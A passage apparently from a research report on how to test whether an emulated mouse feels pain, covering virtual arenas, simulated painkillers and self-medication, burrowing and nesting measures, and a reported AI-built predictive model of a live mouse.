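None of these experiments tested directly for pain. Shocks and strong air puffs are unpleasant, but the mice's responses show that they detected or remembered a threat, and a mouse can flee from a threat that has never hurt it, such as a looming disk.

Giving the mice a drug would not necessarily separate pain from fear, because a sedative or an anti-anxiety drug might reduce freezing as much as an analgesic. In preliminary experiments, Fink and colleagues found that anti-anxiety drugs made mice stop reacting to new smells sooner. A local anesthetic in the tail would be more informative. If mice with numb tails received the same shocks and later showed no fear of the room, the learning must depend on signals from the tail. This result would still not show how unpleasant the shocks had been.

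A closer test would give mice with a nerve injury a choice between two virtual rooms, one of which they had learned to associate with a painkiller. In real chambers, injured animals prefer the place associated with the painkiller and uninjured ones don't. If the same difference appeared in virtual rooms, it would show that this sign of ongoing pain can appear without smell, touch and normal vestibular signals. If it didn't, a researcher would have little reason to expect it from an emulated mouse in the same surroundings.

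### An AI agent's model of a mouse

In December 2026 the biotechnology startup Exin Therapeutics described an experiment in which an AI agent studied a live mouse in a virtual reality chamber. According to Antipov (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 взялся за клонирование живого мозга. Хватило 25 часов*, the company asked Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, to build a "digital twin" of the mouse and let the model decide how. The agent controlled four screens and a sound system, and received video, motion sensor readings, and recordings of electrical activity from the mouse's brain and muscles. The company ruled out some stimuli, such as rapid flashes that could cause seizures.

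Before each set of trials, the agent used its model to predict how the mouse would react. It then ran the trials, compared the results with the prediction and revised the model. It had 25 hours with the mouse over three nights. On the third night, it ran 2,185 trials and retrained the model 12 times.

Exin tested the model on 390 trials that were not in its training data. The correlation between the predicted probability of a response and how often the mouse made it was 0.95 for startling, 0.91 for waking up and 0.78 for starting to move. 新智元's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026) also gives correlations for the recorded signals, which were 0.93 for neck muscle activity, 0.88 for movement and 0.73 for brain activity.

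These figures are correlations, so they do not mean that the model predicted 95 percent of startles correctly. If it gave three sounds startle probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and they startled the mouse 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although every prediction was half the true value. Exin's model often underestimated the strength of the mouse's reactions. It was also much worse with images than with sounds, and it predicted single responses and reactions to unfamiliar stimuli poorly.

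The model is a simulation, not an emulation, because the agent fitted it to the mouse's outputs without a map of the mouse's neurons or synapses. The brain recordings couldn't have supplied that map, since each electrode picks up the combined activity of a great many neurons, and many different circuits could produce the same signal. The model reproduced the mix of slow and fast brain waves during sleep and waking fairly well, but it could do so without reproducing the circuits that generate them in the mouse.

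*AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes another such model, trained on recordings from the mouse visual cortex, that predicts how neurons respond to images. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these kinds of models will help explain how brains work, according to *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026).

Exin's model would be of little use for detecting pain. The agent chose only images and sounds, so the model has no data on how the mouse reacts to heat or injury.

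A predictor like this could still serve as a control. If a predictor trained on such data matched a live mouse's responses in a pain test as well as an emulation did, the emulation's match would be poor evidence that it had reproduced the mouse's pain pathways. The recordings could also help check an emulation copied from the same mouse, since the researcher would know how that mouse had reacted to each sound.

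### Designing a virtual arena

The arena should let an emulated mouse turn freely, and the signals from its simulated inner ear should agree with what it sees. Each chamber should contain different objects, and its walls should not repeat the same pattern. If the emulation has touch sensors or a sense of smell, the floors and odors should differ too. Both chambers should have a shelter that the mouse can reach and an open route out. If only one had a shelter, the mouse might prefer that chamber for reasons unrelated to pain.

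Before using any noxious stimulus, the researcher has to show that the emulated mouse can tell the chambers apart. *Spatial coding dysfunction and network instability in the aging medial entorhinal cortex* describes a task that could be adapted for this. Mice ran along two versions of a virtual track whose hidden reward zones differed. Old mice did worse than younger ones, so even a live mouse with a complete brain may fail the task.

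For an emulated mouse, the researcher could hide food on the left in a room with striped walls and on the right in a room with spotted walls. The mouse would start each trial at the same point, and only the walls would indicate where the food was. If it went to the correct side first in 16 of 20 trials, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing would be about 0.6 percent. As in the milk experiment, the trials would have to begin from slightly different brain states.

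The researcher should then exchange the wall patterns and leave everything else in place. The emulated mouse's choices should follow the patterns. If it kept choosing the same room, it would be relying on something else, such as a difference in how the program loaded the two rooms. Chen and colleagues used a similar control when they rotated their virtual square by 180 degrees, and the firing of all but 7 of 141 place cells rotated with it.

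An emulation with fixed synapses could not learn this task. The researcher could instead compare how its place cells fire in the two rooms. A difference would show that the brain registers which room it is in, but not that it can use this information to choose.

Testing live mice in the same virtual rooms first would also help. If most of them failed to avoid a room where they had been hurt, the same failure in an emulated mouse would not be evidence that it felt no pain.

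## Simulated painkillers and self-administration

An animal can limp from pain or weak muscles, and squint from pain or sleepiness. Painkillers help researchers separate these causes, because a painkiller should reduce a limp only if pain causes it. To run such a test on an emulation, a researcher has to simulate the drug as well as the animal, and the simulated drug can work only if the emulation contains what the drug acts on.

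### The logic of a drug test

*Identifying and Preventing Pain in Animals* (Weary, Niel and colleagues, 2006) recommends comparing four groups: injured and uninjured animals, with and without an analgesic. A good sign of pain appears only in the injured animals that receive no analgesic.

One example is an experiment in which some calves had their horn buds burned off with a hot iron and others had a sham operation. Half of each group received ketoprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Over the next 24 hours, the dehorned calves without ketoprofen flicked their ears often, while the other three groups hardly did. The sham operation ruled out handling as the cause, and ketoprofen's effect on the dehorned calves suggested that the flicking came from pain rather than a mechanical effect of the wound.

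Uninjured animals receive the drug too because some analgesics also sedate. Researchers can also give injured animals a sedative that doesn't relieve pain, to check whether sedation alone changes their behavior. Cobos and Portillo-Salido (2013), in *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, report that the sedative diazepam made rodents with an inflamed hind limb stand more evenly, as a painkiller would, but only at doses that obviously impaired their movement.

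Sedatives are less of a problem when the sign of pain is a loss of normal behavior. *Climbing behavior by mice as an endpoint for preclinical assessment* points out that a painkiller should make an injured mouse climb more, whereas a drug that impairs movement will make it climb even less. Stimulating drugs can still mislead. In *Affective state determination in a mouse model of colitis-associated colorectal cancer*, the opioid buprenorphine made healthy mice burrow more.

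Another check uses an antagonist, a drug that blocks the painkiller's receptor. In *Treatment With the Delta Opioid Agonist UFP-512*, an opioid made the injured paws of mice less sensitive to touch and heat, and two antagonists reversed the effect. This suggests the drug worked through opioid receptors, but it doesn't rule out sedation, since an antagonist would also reverse an opioid's sedative effects. If a sign fades with a painkiller, persists with a sedative and returns with an antagonist, pain relief explains the change better than drowsiness does. But nociception without pain could produce the same results, since morphine can weaken withdrawal reflexes in rats whose spinal cords have been cut off from their brains.

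When a drug has no effect, it may be the wrong drug or the wrong dose. Cobos and Portillo-Salido describe a form of chemically induced arthritis in which anti-inflammatory drugs improve weight bearing early on, while the joint is badly inflamed, but have little effect later. They also report that opioids suppress writhing and responses to formalin at much lower doses than those needed to suppress responses to brief heat. So if a simulated dose of morphine stopped an emulated mouse from writhing but not from flicking its tail away from heat, the mouse would be behaving normally.

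In an emulation, the four groups could be copies of one brain in the same starting state, so differences between individuals would not obscure the result. The injured copy without the drug might be in pain, which is a reason to keep the test short.

### Buprenorphine and the restless mice

The GrimACE study shows that a painkiller can change an animal's behavior in ways that have little to do with pain. After a craniotomy, all 31 mice received the anti-inflammatory drug meloxicam, and 13 of them also received buprenorphine. Four hours after surgery, the mice on buprenorphine moved much more than the others. Over the next few days they weighed less, with losses of about 5 percent in one experiment and 5 to 10 percent in the other.

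Taking movement as a sign of recovery would suggest that buprenorphine had worked very well, but relying on body weight would suggest that it had made the mice worse. Sturman and colleagues attribute the movement to hyperactivity, a well-known side effect of opioids in rodents. On video, the mice moved in short bursts, as if they wanted to settle but couldn't.

The mice's grimace scores were inconclusive. At four hours in the first experiment, the software and both trainees gave lower scores to the mice on buprenorphine, but the expert found no significant difference. In the second experiment, no scorer found a significant difference at four hours.

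The study included no mice that had surgery without a painkiller and none that received buprenorphine without surgery, so it lacked two of the comparisons in the four-group design. Sturman and colleagues cite earlier research in which several painkillers reduced grimacing after a craniotomy, but untreated mice also returned to normal within two days, so a relaxed face at 48 hours is not evidence that a drug worked. *Uncontrolled pain* argues for changing study designs so that each experiment shows what pain and relief look like under its own conditions.

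An emulation might reproduce only some of these side effects. Weight loss requires a model of eating and metabolism, while restlessness requires only the right brain circuits and a body that can move.

### Where painkillers act

The table shows which common painkillers would have something to act on in a brain-only emulation, assuming that the modelers included the relevant molecules.

| Drug | What it acts on | Where it mainly acts | Target in a brain-only emulation |
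|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids, such as morphine | Opioid receptors | Brain, spinal cord and nociceptors | Receptors in the brain |
| Local anesthetics, such as lidocaine | Sodium channels that neurons need to fire | Nerves near the injection | None at the usual site |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs, such as meloxicam | Enzymes that make prostaglandins, which sensitize nociceptors | Injured tissue, with some action in the spinal cord and brain | Enzymes in the brain, but none in injured tissue |
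| Gabapentinoids, such as gabapentin | Part of certain calcium channels | Synapses in the spinal cord and brain | Channels in the brain |
| Suzetrigine | The sodium channel Nav1.8 | Nociceptors | None |

Suzetrigine, which US regulators approved in 2025 for acute pain, is the clearest example of a painkiller whose target is missing from a brain-only emulation. It blocks a channel found mainly in sensory neurons outside the brain, so a simulated dose would do nothing, whether or not the emulation was in pain. A researcher who was feeding recorded nociceptive signals into the brain could imitate the drug by weakening those signals, but this would amount to reducing the stimulus.

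It is less clear how to simulate anti-inflammatory drugs. In *Antinociceptive tolerance to NSAIDs in the anterior cingulate cortex*, researchers injected three of them directly into the cingulate cortex of rats. The rats then took longer to respond to heat on the tail or paws, unless they had first received the opioid antagonist naloxone. The drugs apparently relieved pain by activating the brain's own opioid system. A model made only of neurons and synapses would need added chemistry to reproduce this effect.

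Local anesthetics are easy to imitate in an emulation that has neurons, because the researcher can stop chosen neurons from firing. Gabapentin reduces neurotransmitter release at some synapses, so a researcher could imitate it by weakening those synapses, but would have to know which ones.

### An opioid acting on one neuron

Opioids inhibit many neurons by opening potassium channels. Potassium ions flow out of the cell and make its voltage more negative, which takes it further from the threshold for firing. For a simple model neuron with a steady input, the voltage settles at

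$$V = \frac{g_L E_L + g_K E_K + I}{g_L + g_K}$$

Here *g*~L~ is the conductance of the leak channels, which are always open, and *g*~K~ is the conductance of the potassium channels that the opioid opens. *E*~L~ and *E*~K~ are the voltages toward which the leak and potassium channels pull the cell's voltage, and *I* is the input current.

Suppose the leak conductance is 10 nanosiemens (nS), with *E*~L~ at −65 millivolts (mV), and the input is 180 picoamperes (pA). Without the drug, the voltage heads for (−650 + 180) / 10, or −47 mV. If the threshold is −50 mV, the neuron fires. Now suppose an opioid adds 3 nS of potassium conductance, with *E*~K~ at −90 mV:

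$$V = \frac{-650 - 270 + 180}{13} \approx -57 \text{ mV}$$

The neuron is now silent, but a strong enough input could still make it fire. It needs more than 150 pA to reach the threshold without the drug and more than 270 pA with it. An animal given this dose might ignore a mild burn but still react to a severe one.

The same model can include an antagonist. Suppose the opioid adds up to 4 nS when it occupies every receptor, and the two drugs compete for the receptors:

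$$g_K = 4 \times \frac{D}{D + 1 + N}$$

*D* is the opioid's concentration divided by the concentration at which the opioid alone would occupy half the receptors, and *N* is the same ratio for naloxone. With *D* at 3 and no naloxone, the conductance is 3 nS, as before. Raising *N* to 9 reduces the conductance to 0.92 nS, but the neuron stays silent at −50.6 mV. At an *N* of 19, the conductance is 0.52 nS, the voltage is −49.1 mV and the neuron fires again. A researcher who tried only the lower dose of naloxone might wrongly conclude that the opioid had not acted through its receptors.

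### From one neuron to a whole brain

Adding 3 nS of conductance to every neuron in an emulation would act more like a general anesthetic than a painkiller. A realistic simulated opioid has to act only on neurons with opioid receptors, and its effect depends on what those neurons do. In the periaqueductal gray, opioids silence neurons that normally inhibit the neurons projecting to the medulla. The projecting neurons then fire more and suppress nociceptive signals in the spinal cord. If a modeler put the receptors on the projecting neurons instead, the same drug could make the pain worse.

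A wiring diagram doesn't show where opioid receptors are. Catalogs of gene activity can show which cell types make the receptors, but not whether they sit on the cell body or at the ends of the axon. At the ends of the axon, opioids mainly reduce transmitter release, so the modeler would have to weaken the neuron's outgoing synapses as well as change its voltage.

The modeler also has to work out how much of the drug reaches the brain after a given dose, how fast it disappears and how repeated use makes the receptors less responsive. The brain's own opioids matter because they determine how strongly the system is already suppressing pain. The tail flick and formalin experiments suggest that morphine needs the connections between the forebrain, brainstem and spinal cord for its full effect, so a brain-only emulation could reproduce only part of that effect.

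Researchers have simulated the effects of drugs in models of the whole human brain. To model LSD and psilocybin, they used brain scans to map the density of one type of serotonin receptor, then made each region of the model respond more strongly to its input in proportion to that density. Similar models of the anesthetic propofol increase inhibition according to the density of another receptor. These models set a precedent for using receptor maps to simulate drugs. However, each region represents millions of neurons, and researchers judge the models by how well they match patterns in brain scans. The models contain no nociceptive pathway and control no behavior, so they provide little evidence about whether a simulated painkiller would relieve pain.

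If a modeler adjusts a simulated painkiller until an emulated mouse stops limping, the end of the limp is not evidence that the drug relieved pain. A better method is to set the drug's strength from recordings of single neurons and then observe how the limp changes.

### Animals that medicate themselves

Weary and colleagues describe self-medication as arguably the most convincing choice test for pain. The animal decides whether to take a painkiller, and the researcher measures how much it takes.

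*Opiate self-administration as a measure of chronic nociceptive pain in arthritic rats* (Colpaert, 2001) describes an experiment in which rats could drink a weak solution of the opioid fentanyl. Arthritic rats drank up to 3.4 grams of the solution a day, compared with 0.5 grams for healthy rats. The arthritic rats' intake peaked in the third and fourth weeks after the injection that caused the arthritis, and rose and fell with the disease.

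Colpaert concluded that the arthritic rats drank fentanyl because they were in pain, rather than because opioids are pleasurable and addictive. The best evidence was that dexamethasone, a steroid that disrupted the arthritis, cut their fentanyl intake by 65 percent, to about the level of healthy rats. Naloxone cut intake by 55 percent in arthritic rats and had no effect in healthy ones, but this is harder to interpret because naloxone blocks both an opioid's pain relief and its reward.

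A non-opioid painkiller avoids much of this problem. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes work by Colpaert in which arthritic rats drank a solution of suprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, while healthy rats preferred sugar solution.

Later experiments with opioids have given mixed results. In *Cannabidiol reduces oxycodone self-administration while preserving its analgesic efficacy*, ten rats with a nerve injury took no more oxycodone over five days than eleven rats that had sham surgery. *Chronic inflammatory pain promotes place preference for fentanyl in male rats* (Barattini, Montanari and colleagues, 2023) found that inflammation made male rats more attracted to a place where they had received fentanyl, but did not make rats of either sex take more of it. In *Chronic inflammatory pain reduces fentanyl intake during early acquisition of fentanyl self-administration*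 (Barattini, Gilpin and Pahng, 2024), inflamed rats took less fentanyl than others while they were learning to obtain it. Rats trained to work for an opioid may take it mainly for the reward, so that pain has little effect on how much they take. These results make a normal intake of opioids weak evidence that an animal is free of pain.

### The lame chickens

Almost 30 percent of intensively reared broilers (chickens raised for meat) in the UK are lame, according to *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness* (Caplen, Baker and colleagues, 2013). In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (Danbury, 2000), lame and sound birds learned to tell apart two feeds of different colors, one of which contained the anti-inflammatory drug carprofen. When both feeds were available, lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than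 sound birds did, and the proportion of drugged feed they ate rose with the severity of their lameness.

Lame chickens benefited from carprofen. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, they took about 34 seconds to get through an obstacle course without the drug and 18 seconds with it. Birds that were not lame took about 11 seconds either way, so the drug had not simply made the birds livelier.

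The self-medication result is now in doubt, though. Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance*, note that a 2011 study by Siegel and colleagues failed to replicate it. Caplen and colleagues note that individual birds ate very different amounts and that their lameness changed during the experiment. By the end, the lame birds had no more carprofen in their blood than the non-lame birds, which is hard to reconcile with lame birds medicating themselves more.

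Even if lame birds reliably preferred feed containing carprofen, they might not be seeking pain relief. Carprofen also reduces swelling, so they might prefer it because their joints move more freely and they walk better. Hothersall and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with butorphanol, an opioid that relieves pain without reducing inflammation, but it seemed to make the birds sleepy, and they took longer to cross an obstacle. Carprofen and meloxicam made lame birds stand longer in shallow water before sitting down, but neither made them cross obstacles more often. Knowledge Scotland's *Evidence of pain in broiler chickens* also reports that meloxicam changed neither the gait nor the behavior of moderately lame birds. The chicken studies provide some evidence that lameness hurts, but the case for self-medication is much weaker than it looked in 2000.

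### Self-medication in an emulation

An emulated mouse could take a virtual painkiller by drinking from one of two spouts. The program would detect each sip and adjust the drug's effect on the brain. The mouse has to be able to tell the spouts apart. If the emulation has no working sense of taste, the spouts could have different patterns beside them, like the colored feeds in the chicken experiment. The researcher should swap the patterns in some copies in case the mouse prefers one pattern regardless of the drug.

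The simulation can replace digestion with a short rule. For example, each sip could immediately raise the opioid concentration *D* in the neuron example by 1, after which the concentration would halve every 30 minutes. A single sip would silence the neuron until *D* fell to about 0.23, a little over an hour later. If the mouse were drinking to relieve pain carried by such neurons, it might return about once an hour, and less often if the researcher made the drug last longer. But the timing of its visits would not show whether it was drinking for pain relief or for pleasure, because the pleasure would wear off too.

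A drug that a live animal swallows may take many minutes to work, which makes it harder for the animal to connect the drink with the relief. A simulated painkiller could work at once. This would make the test easier than the one Colpaert's rats and Danbury's chickens faced, which is an advantage if the purpose is to find out whether the emulated mouse is in pain. The mouse must also have the plasticity to learn which spout helps. If it learned to prefer a spout that gave sweet milk but not one that gave immediate pain relief, that would be some evidence that it was not in pain, provided that the simulated drug worked.

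Several controls could help rule out drug reward:

- Offer the drug to an uninjured copy, which should take less of it.
- Repair the simulated injury, as dexamethasone partly did for the arthritic rats, and see whether intake falls.
- Silence the nociceptive signals to the brain, so that the drug has less pain to relieve.
- Offer a drug that is rewarding but is not an opioid. Burgess, Traynor and Jutkiewicz (2024), in *The effects of chronic neuropathic pain on the self-administration*, of fentanyl, included cocaine for comparison.

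In an emulation, the researcher could also remove the opioid receptors from the brain's reward circuits and leave those in the pain pathways, a control that no drug can provide. The reward circuits should stay active, because animals seem to need them to learn from relief as well as from pleasure. Without them, an emulated mouse in severe pain might never learn to take the drug.

### Painkillers better than real ones

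Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which Sandberg also proposed virtual painkillers. These could be better than any real drug because they could start instantly, never wear off and act only on chosen neurons, which could avoid the restlessness that buprenorphine causes in mice. A programmer could even edit the neurons' activity directly instead of imitating a drug.

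The proposal is attractive for experiments unrelated to pain, but real painkillers have the advantage that people have described their effects. People who take morphine say that they hurt less, and morphine acts on similar receptors in mice. Nobody has described the effect of an invented edit, so the researcher would have to judge it by the emulated mouse's behavior, and an edit can remove the behavior without removing the pain.

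The simplest edit that could hide pain without relieving it is one that blocks commands to the muscles. The animal would stop limping and grimacing but might still be in pain, like some surgical patients who were given a muscle relaxant without enough anesthetic and were awake and in pain but unable to move. Blocking plasticity would prevent learned avoidance, and silencing part of the insula might prevent grimacing, but neither would necessarily reduce the pain.

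Developers are especially likely to make this mistake if they choose an edit because it makes the signs go away. They should design the edit using some signs and test it on others, including choices that the mouse can still make. They should also check the brain's outgoing commands, because a brain that keeps sending the command to guard a paw is still responding to the injury.

The researcher could also use self-medication to test the new painkiller, by giving it to an injured mouse and then offering the mouse a different one, such as a simulated opioid, that works through another part of the pathway. If the mouse took more of the opioid than an uninjured copy with the same edit, the new painkiller probably hadn't relieved all of its pain. The edit must not disable the opioid's targets or the mouse's ability to learn, because the mouse would then ignore the opioid even if it was still in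 pain.

Anyone judging another team's claim that an emulated animal shows no pain should ask for a list of edits to the emulation that might suppress pain. A permanent virtual painkiller, added with good intentions early in a project, could make every later pain test negative.

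## Burrowing, nest building and home-cage activity

Pain can stop an animal from doing things it normally does but doesn't need to do to survive. Healthy caged mice empty tubes of pellets and run on wheels, even though they gain little from either. If a mouse stops doing these things after surgery, it has probably lost motivation or finds them harder, and pain is one of the most likely causes.

Evoked tests can miss constant pain. Mice also often look normal after routine abdominal surgery, perhaps because they hide signs of pain from observers. Burrowing, nest building and running can go on overnight with nobody in the room. Fisher and colleagues recommend burrowing as a complement to evoked tests partly because it doesn't depend on an observer's judgment.

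### How laboratories measure these behaviors

In these tests, burrowing means clearing material out of a tube, not digging a tunnel. For mice, the tube is often a plastic bottle holding about 140 grams of food pellets. *RELSA*, which presents a scoring system for the severity of animal experiments, describes a schedule of two practice nights, two baseline nights, and tests on five of the seven nights after surgery. Researchers weigh the pellets left in the bottle or time how long the mouse takes to start. Rats get a larger tube with 2.5 kilograms of gravel.

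To test nest building, an experimenter typically gives a mouse a 3-gram square of pressed cotton in the evening and scores the result the next morning on a scale from 1 to 5:

- 1: the square is almost untouched.
- 2: the mouse has torn up part of it.
- 3: the mouse has shredded most of it but left the pieces scattered.
- 4: the pieces form a flat nest.
- 5: the nest has walls higher than the mouse around most of its edge.

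A quicker version, the time-to-integrate-to-nest test, uses a mouse that already has a nest. The experimenter puts a little fresh nesting material elsewhere in the cage and checks whether the mouse adds it to the nest within ten minutes.

Wheel running is the easiest to automate. A sensor counts the turns, and the score is the distance run each night.

### Burrowing after abdominal surgery

In 2010, researchers in Zurich reported an experiment on 64 mice in four groups of 16. Two groups had a minor abdominal operation under anesthesia, and the other two had only the anesthesia. One group in each pair also received the painkiller carprofen. The researchers then returned each mouse to its cage with a full bottle of pellets and filmed it for 24 hours. The table shows how much longer the mice took to start burrowing than they had two days earlier.

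| Treatment | Average added delay | Mice burrowing by 7 to 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery without carprofen | 10.3 hours | Under 30% |
| Surgery with carprofen | 5.5 hours | 62% |
| Anesthesia alone | 5.4 hours | 70% |
| Anesthesia with carprofen | 4.6 hours | 62% |

The delay after anesthesia alone was about half as long as the delay after untreated surgery. Carprofen removed nearly all of the additional delay after surgery, as expected if pain had caused it. However, the average delays did not differ significantly across the four groups. In an analysis of how many mice had started by each hour, untreated surgery differed significantly from surgery with carprofen and from anesthesia alone, but not from anesthesia with carprofen.

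Once the untreated mice began, they took about as long as the others to empty the bottle, so by then they were physically able to empty it. The researchers checked the mice's posture, fur and movement a day after surgery and found nothing unusual. But many of the mice had already resumed burrowing by then, so the check doesn't show that an observer would have missed the pain at its worst.

### Rats in eight laboratories

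*Cross-centre replication of suppressed burrowing behaviour as an ethologically relevant pain outcome* (Wodarski, Delaney and colleagues, 2016) combined 11 studies from eight laboratories, with 249 male rats in all. Researchers trained the rats in pairs, then measured how much gravel or other material each rat removed alone in an hour. They inflamed one hind paw in some rats and compared these rats with uninjured rats or rats that had a control injection.

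A day later, the rats with inflamed paws removed an average of 374 grams less than their baseline of about 1,100 grams (95% confidence interval 269 to 479). The difference from the controls was significant in 7 of the 11 studies. Burrowing gradually recovered over ten days. Results varied widely between laboratories, from 898 grams less than baseline to 392 grams more. Many of the studies used too few rats because the laboratories had based their sample sizes on a pilot experiment with a difference of 952 grams. Wodarski and colleagues did not test a painkiller, but they cite earlier experiments in which painkillers restored burrowing in rats.

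Mice seem to respond differently from rats. *Deficits in Burrowing Behaviors Are Associated With Mouse Models* (Shepherd, Cloud and colleagues, 2018) found that a nerve injury reduced burrowing and gabapentin restored it, but neither an inflamed paw nor a model of migraine had any effect. The review *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents* states that burrowing can distinguish nerve pain from inflammatory pain, but that can't be true of rodents in general, since rats with inflamed paws burrowed less in the multicenter study. An emulated mouse that went on burrowing with an inflamed paw would match Shepherd's mice, so its burrowing would be poor evidence that it felt no pain.

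### Wheels and cameras

Ottlewski, Häger and colleagues (*Voluntary Wheel Running as Refinement Tool for Postoperative Severity Assessment*, 2026) followed 14 male rats through three operations: implanting a transmitter under the skin, injecting tumor cells into the brain, and removing the tumor. The rats ran less for three nights after the first operation and for two nights after each of the others. Tumor removal, the most invasive operation, reduced running throughout the first night. Yet the results of the daily health check changed in only one rat, and heart rate did not change.

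All the rats received carprofen. Ottlewski and colleagues changed the dosing for the last eight because the first six had too little of the drug in their blood, but the change made no difference to running. Without an untreated group, the experiment can't show how much of the decline was due to pain.

In *Characterization of alterations in spontaneous behaviors in a rat model*, Liptáková, Castelhano-Carlos and colleagues (2025) used cameras to follow many behaviors at once in 35 rats living in groups in a large enclosure with tubes and running wheels. The 23 rats with a nerve injury became more sensitive to von Frey filaments than the 12 that had sham surgery, but over the following four weeks the only overall change in their behavior was that they spent more time huddling with their cage mates. This result is uncertain because all the sham-operated rats of each sex lived in a single group,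 and one group might huddle less than another for reasons unrelated to the injury. Liptáková and colleagues did not test whether a painkiller would reverse the change.

Pérez-Pérez, Maihöfner and colleagues (2026), in *Activity as a readout parameter for neurobehavioral research and severity assessment*, reanalyzed 23 studies of mice and rats. Soon after surgery, rats in a new arena covered about 0.8 standard deviations less ground. The effect was less consistent in comparisons with animals that had sham surgery, which suggests that the sham procedures also reduced activity.

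The choice of activity measure also matters. After liver surgery in rats, distance covered in a new arena was hardly better than chance at identifying which animals were less active in their home cages. In mice with newly implanted brain electrodes, wheel running agreed with home-cage video better than the other measures did. An emulated mouse's activity in an unfamiliar test arena may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in its usual habitat.

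### Other reasons to stop

Burrowing tests began as a way to detect brain disease, and damage to the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex can reduce burrowing without causing pain. If an emulated mouse doesn't burrow into a tube of pellets, an inaccurate brain model is the first explanation to suspect, before pain.

Illness, fear and sedation also reduce burrowing, nesting or running. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* describes researchers using burrowing to track apathy in models of Parkinson's disease and loss of pleasure after stress. Pérez-Pérez and colleagues found that mice confined to a narrow tube for an hour a day ran less on their wheels during the ten-day experiment. In Ottlewski and colleagues' experiment, the rats also ran less when their tumors grew back, which could reflect pain, pressure on the brain or general illness. Room temperature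 affects nesting the most, because a warm mouse has little need for a nest.

A drop in one of these behaviors is therefore good evidence that something is wrong but weak evidence of pain. Checking whether a painkiller restores the behavior can help to separate pain from other causes, but the dose may be too low to work. After sham embryo transfer surgery in several strains of mice, carprofen improved nest scores only at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, at least five times the commonly recommended dose. More movement isn't always a sign of relief, as the restless mice on buprenorphine showed.

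An emulation would make some of these causes easier to exclude. A researcher could simulate an injury without anesthesia, which accounted for much of the delay in Zurich, and keep the temperature and lighting identical for every copy. They could then block the nociceptive signals in one of two injured copies. If only that copy started burrowing again, illness or a fault in the simulated body would be a less likely explanation for why they had stopped.

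### What the virtual habitat must supply

A virtual mouse needs suitable materials and a body that can use them.

| Behavior | Habitat | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Burrowing | A tube of loose pellets or gravel | Paws that can scrape and kick, and a trunk that fits inside the tube without passing through its walls |
| Nest building | Fibers that tear, bend and tangle | Teeth and a working jaw, forepaws that can hold and pull, and a way to lose heat |
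| Wheel running | A wheel that turns under the animal's feet | Legs that can run, with feet that grip the wheel |

Existing bodies fall well short of this. The MIMIC-MJX rat, which can touch only the ground, would pass straight through a pile of gravel.

Physics engines can simulate loose material by treating each grain as a separate object and calculating the forces wherever two grains touch. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of grains. A rat's burrowing tube filled with 2.5 kilograms of gravel would hold about 14,000 stones if they were spheres 5 millimeters across with the density of quartz. If each stone touches six others, the engine has to calculate the forces at about 43,000 contacts at every time step. The same weight of sand, in grains half a millimeter across, would contain about 14 million grains. Smaller grains also need shorter time steps, roughly in proportion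 to their diameter, so simulating an hour of digging in sand would take about 10,000 times as much computation as an hour in gravel.

The mouse test takes much less computation to simulate, because the bottle holds only 70 pellets if each weighs 2 grams. A programmer could also treat sand as a continuous material that flows, which avoids tracking every grain, but then the mouse could not pick up a single grain. A real tunnel would be harder still to simulate, because the soil has to stick together well enough to support a roof.

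Nest material is harder to simulate. If a cotton fiber weighs 4 micrograms, a 3-gram square contains about 750,000 tangled fibers. Physics engines can simulate cords and cloth, but a mouse shredding a cotton pad and weaving the fluff into walls would be much harder. A few hundred flexible paper strips would be more practical. The mouse wouldn't have to tear them, so the researcher would need to score live mice with the same strips before using the usual scale on emulated mice.

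The mouse also needs a reason to build. A simple model of heat loss is

$$H = G\,(T_{\text{body}} - T_{\text{room}})$$

where *H* is the heat lost each second and *G* depends on how well the mouse is insulated. Suppose *G* is 0.03 watts per degree for a mouse without a nest. At a body temperature of 37 °C in a 20 °C room, it loses 0.51 watts. A nest that halves *G* reduces the loss to about 0.26 watts, as if the room had warmed to 28.5 °C. If the virtual body has no temperature, or the brain receives no signals about it, the nest brings no warmth and the mouse may have little reason to build one.

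These tests also take much longer than a tail-flick test. The mice in Zurich needed a full day, and Ottlewski and colleagues' rats ran mostly at night, especially in the first five hours of darkness. An emulation needs a working body clock and a cycle of light and dark to reproduce this pattern. If the emulation ran at a hundredth of normal speed, a one-day burrowing test would take 100 days.

### The baseline problem

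An emulated mouse that has never had anything to dig cannot show a decline in digging. If researchers add a tube of pellets only after the injury, they have no earlier score to compare with, and the mouse may avoid the tube because it is unfamiliar. Healthy mice burrow more on their second attempt than on their first, so a single baseline test is not enough.

Some live animals hardly burrow at all. According to *WERF Endometriosis Phenome and Biobanking Harmonisation Project for Experimental Models*, a set of testing protocols, one or two rats in 20 typically burrow too little to be useful in the test. Baseline scores in the multicenter study ranged from 0 to 2,286 grams, and a rat that removes nothing when healthy can't remove less when in pain. Leaving out the 49 rats that removed less than 500 grams at baseline raised the average decline from 374 to 498 grams.

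Part of that increase may be a statistical artifact, because rats chosen for a high score tend to score lower the next time, even if nothing has happened to them. At one laboratory, leaving out the poor burrowers changed the control rats' burrowing result from a gain of 256 grams to a loss of 87 grams. A researcher who selected only the most active copies of an emulated mouse could make the same mistake unless they compared them with uninjured copies selected in the same way.

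Riedesel, Bach-Hagemann and Abdulbaki (2022), in *Burrowing behaviour of rats*, found that strains differed in how much they burrowed even after training, so a score from one strain is not a safe baseline for another. The best baseline for an emulation would be the habits of the animal it was copied from, recorded over several nights before the brain scan.

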